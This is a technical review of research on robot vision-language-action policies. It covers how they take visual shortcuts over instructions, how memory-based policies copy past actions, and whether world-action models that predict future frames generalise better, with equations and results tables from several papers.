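### Where the shortcut enters

Measuring how often a policy takes a shortcut requires many trials. Gerigk and colleagues looked for a sign of it in the policy's internal activations instead. They averaged the activations of the action expert's last layer over the first frames of each task's demonstrations, which gave one reference point per task. Then they ran the same images with the other task's instruction. Let $h$ be the resulting activations, $c_{\text{task}}$ the reference point for the task in the instruction, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ the one for the task that the image suggests. The action margin is

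$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

The margin runs from −1, where the activations match the instructed task, to 1, where they match the cue. If the reference points are 10 units apart and $h$ is 9 units from the task's point and 3 from the cue's, the margin is 0.6, so the robot will probably follow the camera.

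Across the 21 combinations of the seven policies and three viewpoint differences, the action margin tracked the shortcut rate closely, with a Kendall's tau of 0.83. Kendall's tau compares two rankings, and is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Ties aside, 0.83 means the two measures put about nine in ten pairs of combinations in the same order. The 21 combinations aren't independent, since each policy appears three times. The action margin is easy to compute because it needs only training images and two instructions.

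The researchers then used the margin to trace the shortcut through three of the policies. Using a method called attention knockout, they blocked the action tokens from attending to a single source, such as the image or the instruction, at one layer at a time and recorded how the margin changed. If blocking the image lowers the margin, the image was pushing the policy towards the cue.

All three policies had picked up the cue, but they differed in whether the instruction later outweighed it. In the early layers of all three, the image moved the activations away from the requested task. SmolVLA's later layers used the instruction to move them back towards it. In π0 and the SmolVLM1 version, which were more prone to shortcuts, this correction was weak or even went the wrong way.

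### Making the visual cue unreliable

Gerigk and colleagues' remedy, task scrubbing, makes the cue harder to use during training. A small extra network, the classifier, receives the average of the image tokens and predicts which task the demonstration belongs to. The total loss is

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{action}} + w\,\mathcal L_{\text{task}}$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{task}}$ is the classifier's error and $w$ sets how much it counts. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its error. Normally the same signal would flow back into the visual part of the policy and make the tasks easier to tell apart. Scrubbing reverses the sign of the signal at that point, so the visual part changes in whatever way makes the classifier fail. The classifier then adapts, and the visual part changes again. The visual sign of the task keeps shifting while the instruction stays the same, so the instruction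 becomes the easier one to rely on.

The table shows the effect on LIBERO with the largest difference between viewpoints, averaged over three training runs.

| Policy | Success in crossed tests | Shortcuts in crossed tests | Success in familiar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA with SmolVLM1 | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 37% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
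| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

For π0.5, scrubbing worked in two of the three runs, and in the third the policy still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. The SmolVLA policies improved in familiar tests too. SmolVLA normally keeps its backbone and image encoder frozen, so the researchers had to add a small trainable adapter for the scrubbing to act on. The adapter may account for part of the improvement.

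Scrubbing also worked on a real robot that had to place a cup to the left or right. In training, the cup on the left was always purple, with a blue towel in the background, and the cup on the right was always green, with no towel. The SmolVLM1 version followed these cues in all 40 crossed trials without scrubbing, and succeeded in all 40 with it. Each condition had only one training run, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

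A probe trained afterwards could still predict the task from the scrubbed image features, so they still contained the cue, but the policy's actions no longer depended much on it.

The right value of $w$ varied from 0.175 to 12 across policies and tasks, and the researchers chose it partly by success in crossed tests. An engineer who doesn't know which shortcut the data contain has no such tests. Gerigk and colleagues say choosing $w$ from familiar conditions alone remains an open problem.

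They also tried simply penalising attention from the actions to the image. To track the effect, they measured the policy's language share. They changed the instruction while holding the image fixed, then changed the visual cue while holding the instruction fixed, and compared how far each change moved the activations along the line between the two tasks. If these distances are $S_L$ and $S_V$, then

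$$\text{language share} = \frac{|S_L|}{|S_L| + |S_V|}$$

The penalty raised the language share above 90% in every policy tested, yet π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed trials and π0.5 in 79%. The researchers conclude that the amount of attention doesn't fully capture how information flows. The result is also evidence against using language share as a safety check. The measure uses only the first frame of each trajectory, so it might miss a policy that goes wrong a moment later.

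### Splitting the policy in two

BayesVLA, the system that Xu and colleagues built, gives the instruction a separate job. Bayes' rule lets them write the policy as a product:

$$\pi(a\mid v,\ell) \propto \pi^p(a\mid v)\; L(\ell\mid v,a)$$

The first factor, the prior, is how likely an action is in this scene without an instruction. The second, the likelihood, is how well the instruction fits the action. Suppose people picked up the cup in 90% of the demonstrations in a kitchen and the bowl in 10%. For the instruction "pick up the bowl", the likelihood might be 0.9 for reaching to the bowl and 0.02 for reaching to the cup. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.09 for the bowl and 0.018 for the cup, so the robot reaches for the bowl with a probability of 83%. If the likelihoods were instead 0.6 for the bowl and 0.2 for the cup, the products would be 0.06 and 0.18, and the robot would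 reach for the cup with a probability of 75%.

To pick up an object, BayesVLA takes candidate grasps from AnyGrasp, a model pretrained to propose them. A small network then scores each candidate against the instruction, using frozen features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. For movements after the grasp, BayesVLA first trains a trajectory generator without instructions on half of the data. It then freezes the generator, adds layers that receive the instruction, and trains those layers and the output layer on the other half.

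Xu and colleagues argue that once the visual part of the policy is frozen, the policy can only reduce its loss further by using the instruction. That isn't quite right, because the added layers also receive image features. Splitting the policy also doesn't increase how much the instruction can reduce the loss, which is still limited by how uncertain the instruction is given the image. In the LIBERO tasks they used, a classifier could identify the instruction from a single frame almost perfectly. When they asked for a different object in a familiar scene, their policy, BayesVLA, succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 1% for π0.5 and 0% for π0. They attribute the low rate to the limited variety of instructions in the data.

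BayesVLA did much better on pick-and-place tasks with random layouts and 75 instructions, with success rates of 84% on familiar objects and 56% on new ones. Xu and colleagues report 48% and 38% for π0.5 on these tasks. But *APT*, a later paper by an overlapping team, reports 84% and 70% for π0.5 on a benchmark of the same design, which would leave BayesVLA with no advantage. Comparisons between versions of BayesVLA are more reliable, and in these, removing the split lowered success throughout. Replacing CLIP's features with those of the more capable Qwen2.5-VL also lowered success, from 84% to 66% on familiar objects. The researchers think CLIP works better because it represents images and text in a shared space.

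### Rewarding the difference that words make

LangForce, from Lian and colleagues, trains a version of the policy with the instruction and a version without it together. It tries to increase the ratio between the probabilities that the two versions give an action. The logarithm of this ratio is

$$R = \log \pi(a\mid v,\ell) - \log p(a\mid v)$$

If an action has a probability of 0.9 with or without the instruction, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. If the instruction raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the logarithm is about 2.2. By Bayes' rule, $R$ also measures how much easier the instruction is to predict once the action is known, so it depends on $p(\ell\mid v,a)$, the probability of the instruction given the image and the action.

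Both versions use the same backbone, with 64 additional tokens that collect information for the action expert. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the additional tokens can contain only visual information when they come before the instruction. Placing them after the instruction lets them contain information from it too, and the robot uses this order when it acts.

LangForce estimates $p(\ell\mid v,a)$ by how well the backbone predicts the instruction from the image and the additional tokens in the first arrangement. But those tokens depend only on the image, so they can't add any information about the instruction. The training term therefore can't measure what the formula describes, though it may help in some other way.

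LangForce seems to help. In SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the training recordings, success rose from 55.2% for the base model to 57.5% with the additional tokens, 61.3% with both arrangements, and 66.5% with the ratio term as well. On a real arm trained with green, blue and yellow blocks, LangForce succeeded with a red block in 9 of 30 trials, compared with 2 of 30 for the base model. Success rates don't distinguish choosing the wrong object from dropping the right one.

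Lian and colleagues also tested whether preserving the backbone's ability to produce language is enough. They trained the base model on the extra task of predicting the instruction from the image, and its success rate in SimplerEnv rose only to 56.9%. The model still wrote fluent text, but when asked what a VLA was, it answered "VLA is a blue cloth".

### Does it help to protect the backbone?

Many engineers suspect that a VLA ignores instructions because robot training damages its backbone. A new action expert starts with random weights, so it makes large errors. If training passes these errors back into the backbone, they can overwrite what it learned from images and text, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains.

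One option is to freeze the backbone, which preserves everything it learned in pretraining but makes the policy worse at its tasks, according to *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026). *MAPS* (2025) froze different parts of a VLA. Freezing the language model reduced the success rate to nearly zero in SimplerEnv and by up to 60% on LIBERO. Freezing the image encoders generally helped, though some combinations of frozen parts improved results on one benchmark and worsened them on another.

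Some of the damage from freezing may come from the way the action component is connected. *VLA-Adapter* (2025) found that a version of OpenVLA didn't work at all with a frozen backbone. The tokens meant to collect information for its actions start as zeros and stay that way unless the backbone is trained. *VLA-Adapter* uses tokens that can be trained separately.

Other methods protect the backbone only partly. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) keeps a frozen copy of the image encoder beside a trainable one. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) protects the early layers and mixes image captions into the robot data. *ChatVLA-2* (2025) trains on robot and image-text data together before freezing the backbone, but still reports that many of the original model's abilities disappear.

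Knowledge insulation, the method used in π0.5, stops the action expert's gradients from reaching the backbone. The backbone instead learns to predict actions as discrete tokens, so it can still adapt to the robot. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that language following improves with this method but is "still far from perfect", probably because of correlations in the training data.

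Gerigk and colleagues' results support that explanation. The SmolVLM1 version of SmolVLA, whose architecture normally keeps the backbone frozen, still followed the background in every crossed trial in RoboTwin. An intact backbone can supply the right features, but the action expert still has to learn to use them.

### Pretraining the action expert

*APT* instead starts by training the action expert to predict actions from images, with the instruction hidden and the backbone frozen. In the second stage, the researchers double the number of layers, add the instruction, and train on the full data. A learned gate at each layer controls how much of the backbone's output enters.

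The first stage trains a policy that ignores instructions. It may still help because the expert can already move the arm sensibly when the instruction arrives, so only the instruction can correct more of the remaining errors. The expert also no longer starts out sending large, random errors into the backbone.

The researchers varied the two factors separately on the pick-and-place tasks. The table gives success rates.

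| Action expert | Backbone | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | Trained | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| Random start | Shielded | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Pretrained | Shielded | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |
| Pretrained | Trained | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

Pretraining the expert raised success in the three new conditions by 16 to 50 percentage points. Shielding the backbone from the expert's errors made little consistent difference, and with a pretrained expert, the unshielded version did better with new objects. This suggests that shielding matters less once the expert is pretrained.

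On a real robot, the APT policy succeeded in 61 of 80 trials with new objects, compared with 36 of 80 for π0.5. The two policies represented actions differently, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. A more revealing test combined two familiar tasks in one instruction, such as putting a tea bag in a box and closing it, then placing a pepper on a plate. π0.5 could do each task when instructed separately, but it nearly always failed when given both at once, typically by trying to put everything in the box. The APT policy still performed well with the combined instructions.

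### When more influence is the wrong kind

The same paper compared several methods on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that modifies familiar LIBERO tasks. It either swaps the positions of the objects and keeps the instruction, or keeps the scene and changes which object the instruction names. The table averages the results over four groups of tasks.

| Policy | Objects swapped | Different object requested |
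|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT, backbone shielded | 20% | 18% |
| APT, backbone trained | 27% | 28% |

LangForce was much better than π0.5 at responding to a new request but worse at finding an object that had moved. *APT* suggests that LangForce relies so heavily on language that it neglects the camera image. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar problem in π0.5, where the direct route from words to action led the robot to the object's old position. An instruction can help a policy find an object in the image, or it can trigger a memorised movement, and a method that only gives words more influence may strengthen either effect.

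The crossed tests of task scrubbing changed the camera, background or cup colour but kept the two destinations or bowl positions from training, so a policy could have passed them just by linking each instruction to a place. To find out whether a scrubbed policy locates the named object, researchers would also have to move the objects.

Even the best method in the table failed in nearly three quarters of trials. Some of these failures came from poor control, since the paper notes that in one group of tasks APT often followed the instruction but hit an obstacle.

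### Obeying a goal and working one out

When these methods succeed, the robot follows its instruction, which is valuable. In a crossed test, this is also good evidence that the instruction influences the action. But someone has already stated the goal in words. If a robot watches someone reach for a cup that always stands beside a bowl, and nobody says what the person is reaching for, there is no instruction whose influence a training method could restore.

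Task scrubbing needs labels that assign each demonstration to a task, and Gerigk and colleagues tested it with only two tasks at a time. The labels also reflect a judgement about which actions the image should influence. Whether the cups are purple or green shouldn't determine where the robot puts them if the instruction says left or right. But if an engineer labelled a driver's recordings "braking" and "driving on" and scrubbed whatever in the image distinguished the two, the visual part of the policy would learn to discard information about the pedestrians the driver braked for. The method removes visual differences between the labelled tasks whether or not they are reasons for the demonstrator's actions, so somebody who already knows those reasons has to choose the labels.

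Instructions also leave out much of what people want. Somebody who says "put the cup on the table" usually wants the coffee to stay in it. The demonstrations may show this, because the person always holds the cup upright, but a policy could copy the angle without learning that the coffee is the reason for it. Researchers could test this by giving the robot an empty cup that fits through a narrow gap only when tipped on its side, and seeing whether the robot tips it.

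## Can a vision-language model stop a policy with memory from repeating the past?

An instruction such as "put two spoons of sugar in the coffee" doesn't specify how many spoons the robot has already put in. The camera doesn't show this either, because the sugar dissolves. After one spoon the robot should go back for another, and after two it should stop, but the two situations look the same. A policy that uses only the current image can't tell them apart, however good its features are.

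Even so, most VLAs use only the current observation. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* explains that long histories take a lot of computation to process and that policies trained on them can pick up cues that don't cause the correct action. Copying the previous action is the best-known example. Past images also show how fast the demonstrator worked and which route the arm took, and either may predict the next action in the recordings.

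A vision-language model can recognise events such as a spoon emptying into a cup, so it might be able to give the policy only the past moments that matter.

### Policies that make too little of the past

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, checked whether newer robot policies still copy their own past actions. They compared regression policies, which output a single best guess at the action, with diffusion policies. A diffusion policy refines random noise into a sequence of actions, much as flow matching does, so it can represent several ways of doing the same task.

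They reused Wen and colleagues' test for copying, in which a small network predicts the next action from earlier ones. If the network's error is $\epsilon_{\pi}$ for the policy and $\epsilon_{\pi^*}$ for the demonstrator, the action predictability ratio is

$$\frac{\epsilon_{\pi^*}}{\epsilon_{\pi}}$$

A ratio above 1 means the policy's past predicts its next action better than the demonstrator's past predicts the demonstrator's, which suggests copying. On three simulated tasks, regression policies scored above 1. Diffusion policies had the opposite problem, with ratios roughly 10 to 100 times lower than the demonstrator's.

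Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies underuse past actions. *SmoLSTM* (2026) describes a similar problem in a small VLA with memory. More than 200 new observation tokens arrive at every step, and reacting to them is the fastest way to reduce the training loss, so the policy never learns to use its memory. To fix this, the paper hides the whole observation at 15% of training steps, leaving the policy with only its memory.

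The ratio is an imperfect measure, though, because it comes from the policy's own runs, and a policy that fumbles will act erratically whether or not it uses its history. A high ratio also doesn't mean that history hurts performance. On the same three tasks, regression policies with a history succeeded in 78%, 40% and 51% of trials, compared with 19%, 14% and 48% for those without one.

### Predicting actions already taken

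Earlier remedies for copying tried to remove the previous action from the policy's features. Torne and colleagues' method, past-token prediction (PTP), does the reverse. The policy receives the observations from the last $k$ steps and has to output the actions it took during those steps as well as the next $h$:

$$\hat a_{t-k:t+h} = \pi_\theta(o_{t-k:t})$$

Reconstructing past actions is useful because it forces the policy to keep information about what it has done. While the robot is running, the policy can also generate several candidate sequences, and the robot follows the one whose reconstructed past best matches what it really did. Choosing among five candidates instead of taking the first raised success by about 5% on three difficult tasks.

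The table shows success rates for diffusion policies in simulation. The last two tasks were designed to need memory. In one, the robot has to return a block to where it found it.

| Task | Two latest frames | Longer history | Longer history with PTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 67% | 59% | 62% |
| Square | 79% | 17% | 89% |
| Tool Hang | 51% | 0% | 75% |
| Transport | 60% | 0% | 67% |
| Long-horizon ALOHA | 28% | 20% | 98% |
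| Long-horizon Square | 12% | 3% | 93% |

Adding history without PTP lowered success on every task, including the two that require history. On four real-robot tasks, policies with PTP averaged 70% success, while policies without history averaged 15%. Policies with history but no PTP almost never succeeded on three of the four.

The improvement came from training the policy head, the part that turns features into actions, not from better image features. On Push-T, Torne and colleagues applied PTP to the head alone or to the image encoder alone. Using it on the head alone worked as well as using it on the whole policy, while using it on the encoder alone did much worse.

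### Showing the policy only key moments

PTP helps less when the robot's past actions don't show how much of the task it has completed. In a drawer search, for example, the arm pulls away from a drawer both after finding it empty and after failing to open it. A policy can reconstruct that movement perfectly without retaining whether the drawer has been searched.

Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, make this point and propose an alternative, Big Picture Policies (BPP), in which a vision-language model chooses what the policy remembers. It works as follows:

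1. For each task, a person writes a yes-or-no question about a key event, such as whether a drawer is open.
2. Once a second, the vision-language model Gemini 3 Pro receives the latest image and the one from its previous query, and answers the question.
3. When the answer changes from no to yes, the system saves that frame. This keeps one frame per event, even if the drawer stays open for ten seconds.
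4. The policy receives the saved frames and the current observation, and learns by ordinary behavioural cloning.

If $\phi(o_t)$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the key frames are those at the times

$$\mathcal K = \{t : \phi(o_t)=1 \text{ and } \phi(o_{t-1})=0\}$$

Gemini takes three to five seconds to answer, so during training the policy doesn't receive a key frame until three seconds after the event. A separate diffusion policy, with image encoders of an ordinary design, chooses all the actions. In *MemER* (2025), an earlier system, a vision-language model instead picks key frames and then gives a low-level controller instructions in words for what to do next. Mark and colleagues object that such a controller fails if it needs memory in the middle of a step.

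BPP was tested on a real two-armed robot in four tasks. The robot had to find a key in one of six drawers, put exactly two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl and then press a button, swap the mug in a coffee machine for another, or take apart a stack of three pieces and rebuild it in the same order.

| What the policy receives | Average | Drawers | Marshmallows | Mugs | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
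| Current frame only | 14.4% | 11.1% | 40% | 0% | 6.5% |
| Full history | 12.8% | 0% | 25% | 5% | 21% |
| Full history, trained with PTP | 31.8% | 0% | 35% | 40% | 52% |
| Key frames (BPP) | 53.6% | 33.3% | 65% | 60% | 56% |

The stacking figures are the average share of the puzzle completed, not success rates. BPP and PTP each finished the whole puzzle in two of 18 trials. Counting only complete successes would lower BPP's average to about 42% and PTP's to about 22%, so BPP's average would still be about twice PTP's.

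Policies given only the current frame got stuck in loops, such as opening and closing the same drawer. In the marshmallow task, policies given the full history sometimes went through the motion of dropping a handful with an empty gripper, or went back to grasp again when they already had some. They seemed to be replaying the demonstrations regardless of what was in front of them. BPP usually searched the drawers without returning to one it had checked.

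*KEMO* (2026), by another group, found a similar advantage for frames chosen by event. A robot that had to remember covered blocks succeeded in three of 12 trials with event-based frames, one with the most recent frames, and none with evenly spaced frames. These numbers are tiny, but the paper gives a plausible reason why evenly spaced frames did badly. When the robot has to retry a step, the run gets longer and the frames land on different moments than they did in training.

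### Coverage of histories

Mark and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is coverage, meaning how many of the histories a robot might encounter also appear in its training data. If a robot makes ten attempts and each can succeed or fail, there are 1,024 possible histories, even before counting differences in timing or position. A skilled demonstrator who rarely fails will produce very few of them. If the policy sees one frame for each success, all histories with the same number of successes look much alike, and that number can take only 11 values, from 0 to 10.

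In one of two other relevant experiments, they varied the length of the action chunk, the sequence of actions that the policy predicts at once. They used a simulated task, Fixed-Password, in which the robot enters 1112134 on nine buttons whose arrangement changes every time. They trained policies with history to predict either 10 or 50 actions ahead, then probed each policy's features for the number of buttons it had pressed.

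The probe worked well on the demonstrator's runs for both short and long chunks. On the policies' own runs, it got worse by a factor of 7.2 with short chunks and 2.9 with long ones. Longer chunks greatly improved the performance of policies with history, but made little difference to a policy that received the true count from the simulator. A policy trained on chunks of 50 still did better even when it carried out only ten actions before predicting again, so the benefit came from what it had learned, not just from making fewer decisions.

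Repeating the driver's last action becomes less accurate when a policy must predict a longer chunk of actions. In the recording with ten pedestrians, this strategy is wrong on only 20 of 1,000 frames when predicting one frame ahead. When predicting ten frames ahead, it is wrong on 200, no better than never braking. A policy that watches the road can't foresee every pedestrian either, but it can notice one approaching the kerb.

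The other experiment added demonstrations of the mug task. The main comparison had used 200 of the 900 that the researchers collected. More demonstrations at first made the policy with full history worse, perhaps because they came from several people with different habits, but with enough of them it caught up with BPP. This is consistent with the policy having lacked examples of different histories, although the experiment covered only one task.

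### Training the encoder on the true state

In Fixed-Password, the last digit isn't enough to choose the next one, since a 1 can be followed by a 1, a 2 or a 3. A policy can therefore fail if it loses track of how many buttons it has pressed, and the obvious remedy is to train it to keep count. Mark and colleagues tried this by adding a loss that trained the image encoder to predict the true number of buttons pressed, which the simulator records.

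The encoder's predictions improved on held-out demonstrations, but their accuracy on the policy's own runs fell from 86% to 18%, barely above the 14% expected from guessing among the seven possible counts. The policy's success, measured as the share of buttons pressed in the right order, fell from 56% to 19%.

The encoder had evidently learned a cue that matched the count in the demonstrations but not elsewhere. The researchers don't identify the cue, but it may have been pace. If the demonstrators worked at a steady speed, frames taken a second apart would show a familiar pattern for each count, and a robot that hesitated would produce a different one.

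This counts against the view that the right features are enough to make an imitator act for the right reasons. The researchers trained the encoder on the true values of the relevant variable, instead of leaving it to learn the variable by itself. A probe tested on held-out demonstrations would have shown the features improving while the policy got much worse.

An accurate count can still help, since the policy that received it from the simulator did much better than the one that had to infer it from history. But the extra loss could not provide a feature that stayed accurate when the robot's behaviour differed from the demonstrator's. Mark and colleagues blame limited coverage in the demonstrations, because more accurate labels on the same histories can't teach the encoder what the count should be after a kind of mistake the demonstrators never made.

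Gemini didn't learn to recognise an open drawer from these demonstrations, so it couldn't have learned from them to treat the demonstrators' pace or habits as signs that a drawer is open. In two simulated tasks, including Fixed-Password, researchers could infer the state from BPP's history about as accurately on BPP's own runs as on the demonstrator's.

### Can a policy cope with the whole history?

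BPP's key frames may also have helped because they covered more of the past. In the drawer search, the policy with "full history" received five past frames covering 25 seconds, although a successful search could take up to 90 seconds. Its input no longer included the frame of a drawer it had checked 30 seconds earlier, while BPP's still did. Mark and colleagues chose windows long enough for an ideal policy, but a robot that keeps retrying needs longer ones.

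In *SimpleMemVLA*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a policy much more of its past: in most tests, up to 60 seconds of video at two frames a second, with a timestamp on each group of frames. The backbone, Qwen3.5-4B, is a vision-language model pretrained to read video in this format. On RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated memory tasks, the policy succeeded 88.3% of the time. With the same backbone and training data, a version that kept eight evenly spaced frames reached 31.5%, and two versions that compressed the history into a small memory reached 22.6% and 20.6%. None of these versions chose its frames by event, so the comparison doesn't test BPP's approach.

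Yin and colleagues also tested whether the policy responded to the right past events. They edited the earlier video but kept the current image and instruction the same. When they masked one completed pick-and-place in a counting task, the policy counted one fewer and did one more. In another task, they replaced footage of a red block being covered with footage of the block going under a different cover, and the policy chose the cover in the new footage. Masking irrelevant moments made no difference. A policy that just replayed its demonstrations would not have changed its behavior to match these edits.

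This success is in some tension with the state-prediction result. Yin and colleagues also trained their policy to predict the state of the task, as a sentence about the current step, such as picking something up for the fourth time. The action head receives the history only through the model's internal representation of that sentence. Here, predicting the state worked on the policy's own runs. The video pretraining may explain the difference, but so may the timestamps or the far greater number of frames. Yin and colleagues didn't test a backbone without video pretraining.

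Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, also got good results without any special method against copying. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) added memory to the company's VLA, π0.6. The new policy matched the original on tasks that need dexterity but no memory, where adding history has often made policies worse. The researchers credit their varied pretraining data, which included ordinary video, the robot's own attempts and human corrections.

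That explanation fits the coverage argument, since a robot's own attempts contain mistakes that careful demonstrations lack. But they didn't test it by training a policy without those attempts. They did compare the policy with one that received memory only in the final stage of training, and that one used its memory noticeably less well. Both had started from models trained on varied robot data, so the comparison shows that practising with memory early helps, but not which data mattered.

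### Who decides which moments matter?

In BPP, people decided what counted as a key event. They knew that a robot searching for a key should remember which drawers it had opened, so they wrote a question about opened drawers for the vision-language model. The model detected the events but did not infer from the demonstrations that they mattered.

A badly chosen question can create its own shortcut. For the marshmallow task, Mark and colleagues ask the model whether the robot has just dropped marshmallows into the bowl, but instruct it to answer yes if the gripper is open above the bowl and was closed before. An empty gripper that opens there also meets this condition. They report that the model sometimes counted these empty drops as handfuls, and the robot then pressed the button too early. They describe these as the model's errors, but yes was the correct answer under the prompt's wording.

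Other systems learn to select frames, but people still specify what they should select. *MomentMem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language model on recordings with the key segments already marked. The model worked in new surroundings without retraining, but it needed a few marked examples to adapt to a new task. The robot then succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 44.3% when the model had the full set of examples. In *KeyMemVLA* (2026), an annotator writes rules for which steps of a task to remember.

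It can be hard to write one rule for what a robot should remember during a task, because the same event may matter for one decision and not for another. A robot counting spoons of sugar should ignore a missed scoop, but when it decides how to hold the spoon, the miss is evidence that its grip was wrong. MEM uses two kinds of memory. Its long-term memory is a written summary that leaves out failed attempts. This worked much better than a list of every step tried, because demonstrations rarely contain the repeated steps that fill such a list when a robot struggles. MEM's short-term memory is video, which includes the failures. After training on human corrections, the robot used these failures to change its grasp height when it had missed a chopstick, or to try opening a fridge door from the other side.

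Mark and colleagues suggest that a language model could write the key-event questions for new tasks, though they haven't tried it. To write them from demonstrations alone, the model would have to work out what the demonstrator was keeping track of. In the marshmallow task, the researchers emptied the target bowl only every two or three episodes, so that the policy couldn't use the amount in the bowl to tell when to stop. Had the bowl always started empty, the recordings would have fitted both a person who counted two handfuls and a person who stopped when there seemed to be enough. A policy imitating the first person would need to remember each drop, while one imitating the second would need only the current image.

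## Does learning to predict the future teach a policy what the demonstrator wanted?

A recording shows both the demonstrator's actions and their results. Most VLAs are trained only to match the actions, so they learn nothing directly from the results. A world-action model (WAM) is also trained to predict the frames that follow. People act to bring about results, so a policy that can predict those results might come closer to sharing the demonstrator's goal.

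### Learning from frames as well as actions

A WAM starts from a video generator, a network that has learned from huge amounts of ordinary video to produce realistic frames. Engineers attach an action expert, much like the one in a VLA, and train both on demonstrations. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, describe the usual recipe. The video network $u_\theta$ learns by flow matching, as π0.5's action expert does, but it works on the recorded future frames, which an encoder compresses into vectors $y$. Given the current frame $o$, the instruction $\ell$ and a mixture of frames and random noise, $y^\tau = (1-\tau)\,y + \tau\,\epsilon$, the network predicts the direction from the frames to the noise. Its loss is the average of

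$$\mathcal L_{\text{video}} = \lVert u_\theta(y^\tau, \tau \mid o, \ell) - (\epsilon - y)\rVert^2$$

The action expert has a similar loss for the demonstrator's movements and can read the video network's internal features. Training minimises the two together:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{action}} + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{video}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the video counts. To generate a future, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, ten in these experiments.

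The developers of WAMs such as DreamZero, Cosmos Policy and mimic-video expect them to generalise better than VLAs, for reasons that Zhou and colleagues summarise. The video generator has already learned a good deal about how scenes change, whereas a VLA's backbone was trained mostly on still images with text. Future frames also provide far more to learn from than actions alone. Once the model can predict what should happen next, the action expert only has to find the movement that would make it happen, a skill that may carry over to new tasks.

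However, what happens next in a demonstration depends on what the demonstrator chose to do, so predicting the frames is itself a kind of imitation. If a person always reaches for a cup, and the cup is always beside a bowl, then "the hand goes to the cup" and "the hand goes to the place beside the bowl" predict the same video. The two rules therefore have the same video loss, just as they have the same action loss.

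### Acting with and without a predicted future

Generating video is slow, so engineers disagree about whether a WAM needs to do it while the robot is working. An explicit WAM generates future frames along with each sequence of actions, and its action expert takes them as input while they are being generated. A latent WAM learns to predict the future during training but skips this step when it acts.

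Zhou and colleagues compared the two designs using the same video generator (Wan2.2-5B), data and amount of training. The only difference was whether the action expert could attend to the part of the video network that represents the future. They tested both designs on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, which alters the camera, lighting, background, object layout, image noise, instruction wording or the robot's starting position.

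They also withheld one of LIBERO's four suites at a time and trained on the other three. In one version, the models had no data on the withheld tasks. In the other, the video network also trained on videos of those tasks, without any record of the robot's actions.

| Test | Explicit WAM | Latent WAM |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Altered conditions (LIBERO-Plus) | 67.7% | 53.8% |
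| Familiar tasks, 10 demonstrations each | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| Withheld tasks, no data | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| Withheld tasks, with action-free video | 69.9% | 5.9% |

The designs perform almost equally on familiar tasks, which explains why earlier work found little reason to keep the predicted future. They differ when something changes, and most on the withheld tasks. Both video networks had trained on video of those tasks, but only the explicit WAM's action expert had learned to turn predictions into movements.

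The same pattern appeared on a real two-armed robot. The average score, which gives partial credit for completing parts of a task, was about 87% for both designs in familiar conditions. It fell to 68% for the explicit WAM and 25% for the latent one when the researchers changed the lighting, layout or background.

### One pass over pure noise

The explicit WAM doesn't seem to need a finished video, though. Zhou and colleagues stopped a trained explicit WAM's video network after a set number of its ten steps, without retraining the model. On LIBERO Spatial, with a single step, it beat the latent WAM by 26 points under altered conditions and by 90 points on withheld tasks with video. The other nine steps added at most 1.8 points in any test.

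This is surprising, because during the first pass the "future" that the network receives is pure noise. But the loss explains why the pass is useful. When $\tau = 1$, the input contains no information about the recorded future, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is

$$u^* = \epsilon - \mathbb E[\,y \mid o, \ell\,]$$

To predict well, the network has to estimate the average future from the current frame and the instruction. The estimate may be blurry, but the internal features behind it could already give the action expert rough information about what will happen.

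Another experiment suggests that the benefit doesn't come only from extra computation. The researchers trained the models with learned vectors or zeros in place of the noise. On withheld tasks with video, success fell from 97% to about 10%. They think the noise works because the video generator learned to handle it in pretraining.

Zhou and colleagues used the finding to build Simple-WAM, which makes one pass over noise when it acts and receives pure noise in about half of its training. It reached 79.5% under altered conditions and took 75 milliseconds per sequence of actions, compared with 287 for the explicit WAM and 62 for the latent one. They suggest that it does better than the explicit WAM under altered conditions because a change in lighting or camera angle can corrupt a generated video but not noise.

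The paper tests only one size of video generator, without pretraining on large robot datasets. It reports 84.4% under altered conditions for π0.5, a VLA that did have such pretraining, so π0.5's lead doesn't show that VLAs are better.

### What the withheld tasks show

Without data on the withheld tasks, Simple-WAM succeeded 10.1% of the time, about the same as π0.5's 9.4%. With video of those tasks, its success rate rose to 73.6%. On the real robot, its score on a withheld task of storing objects in a given order rose from 2% to 88% after it trained on video of that task.

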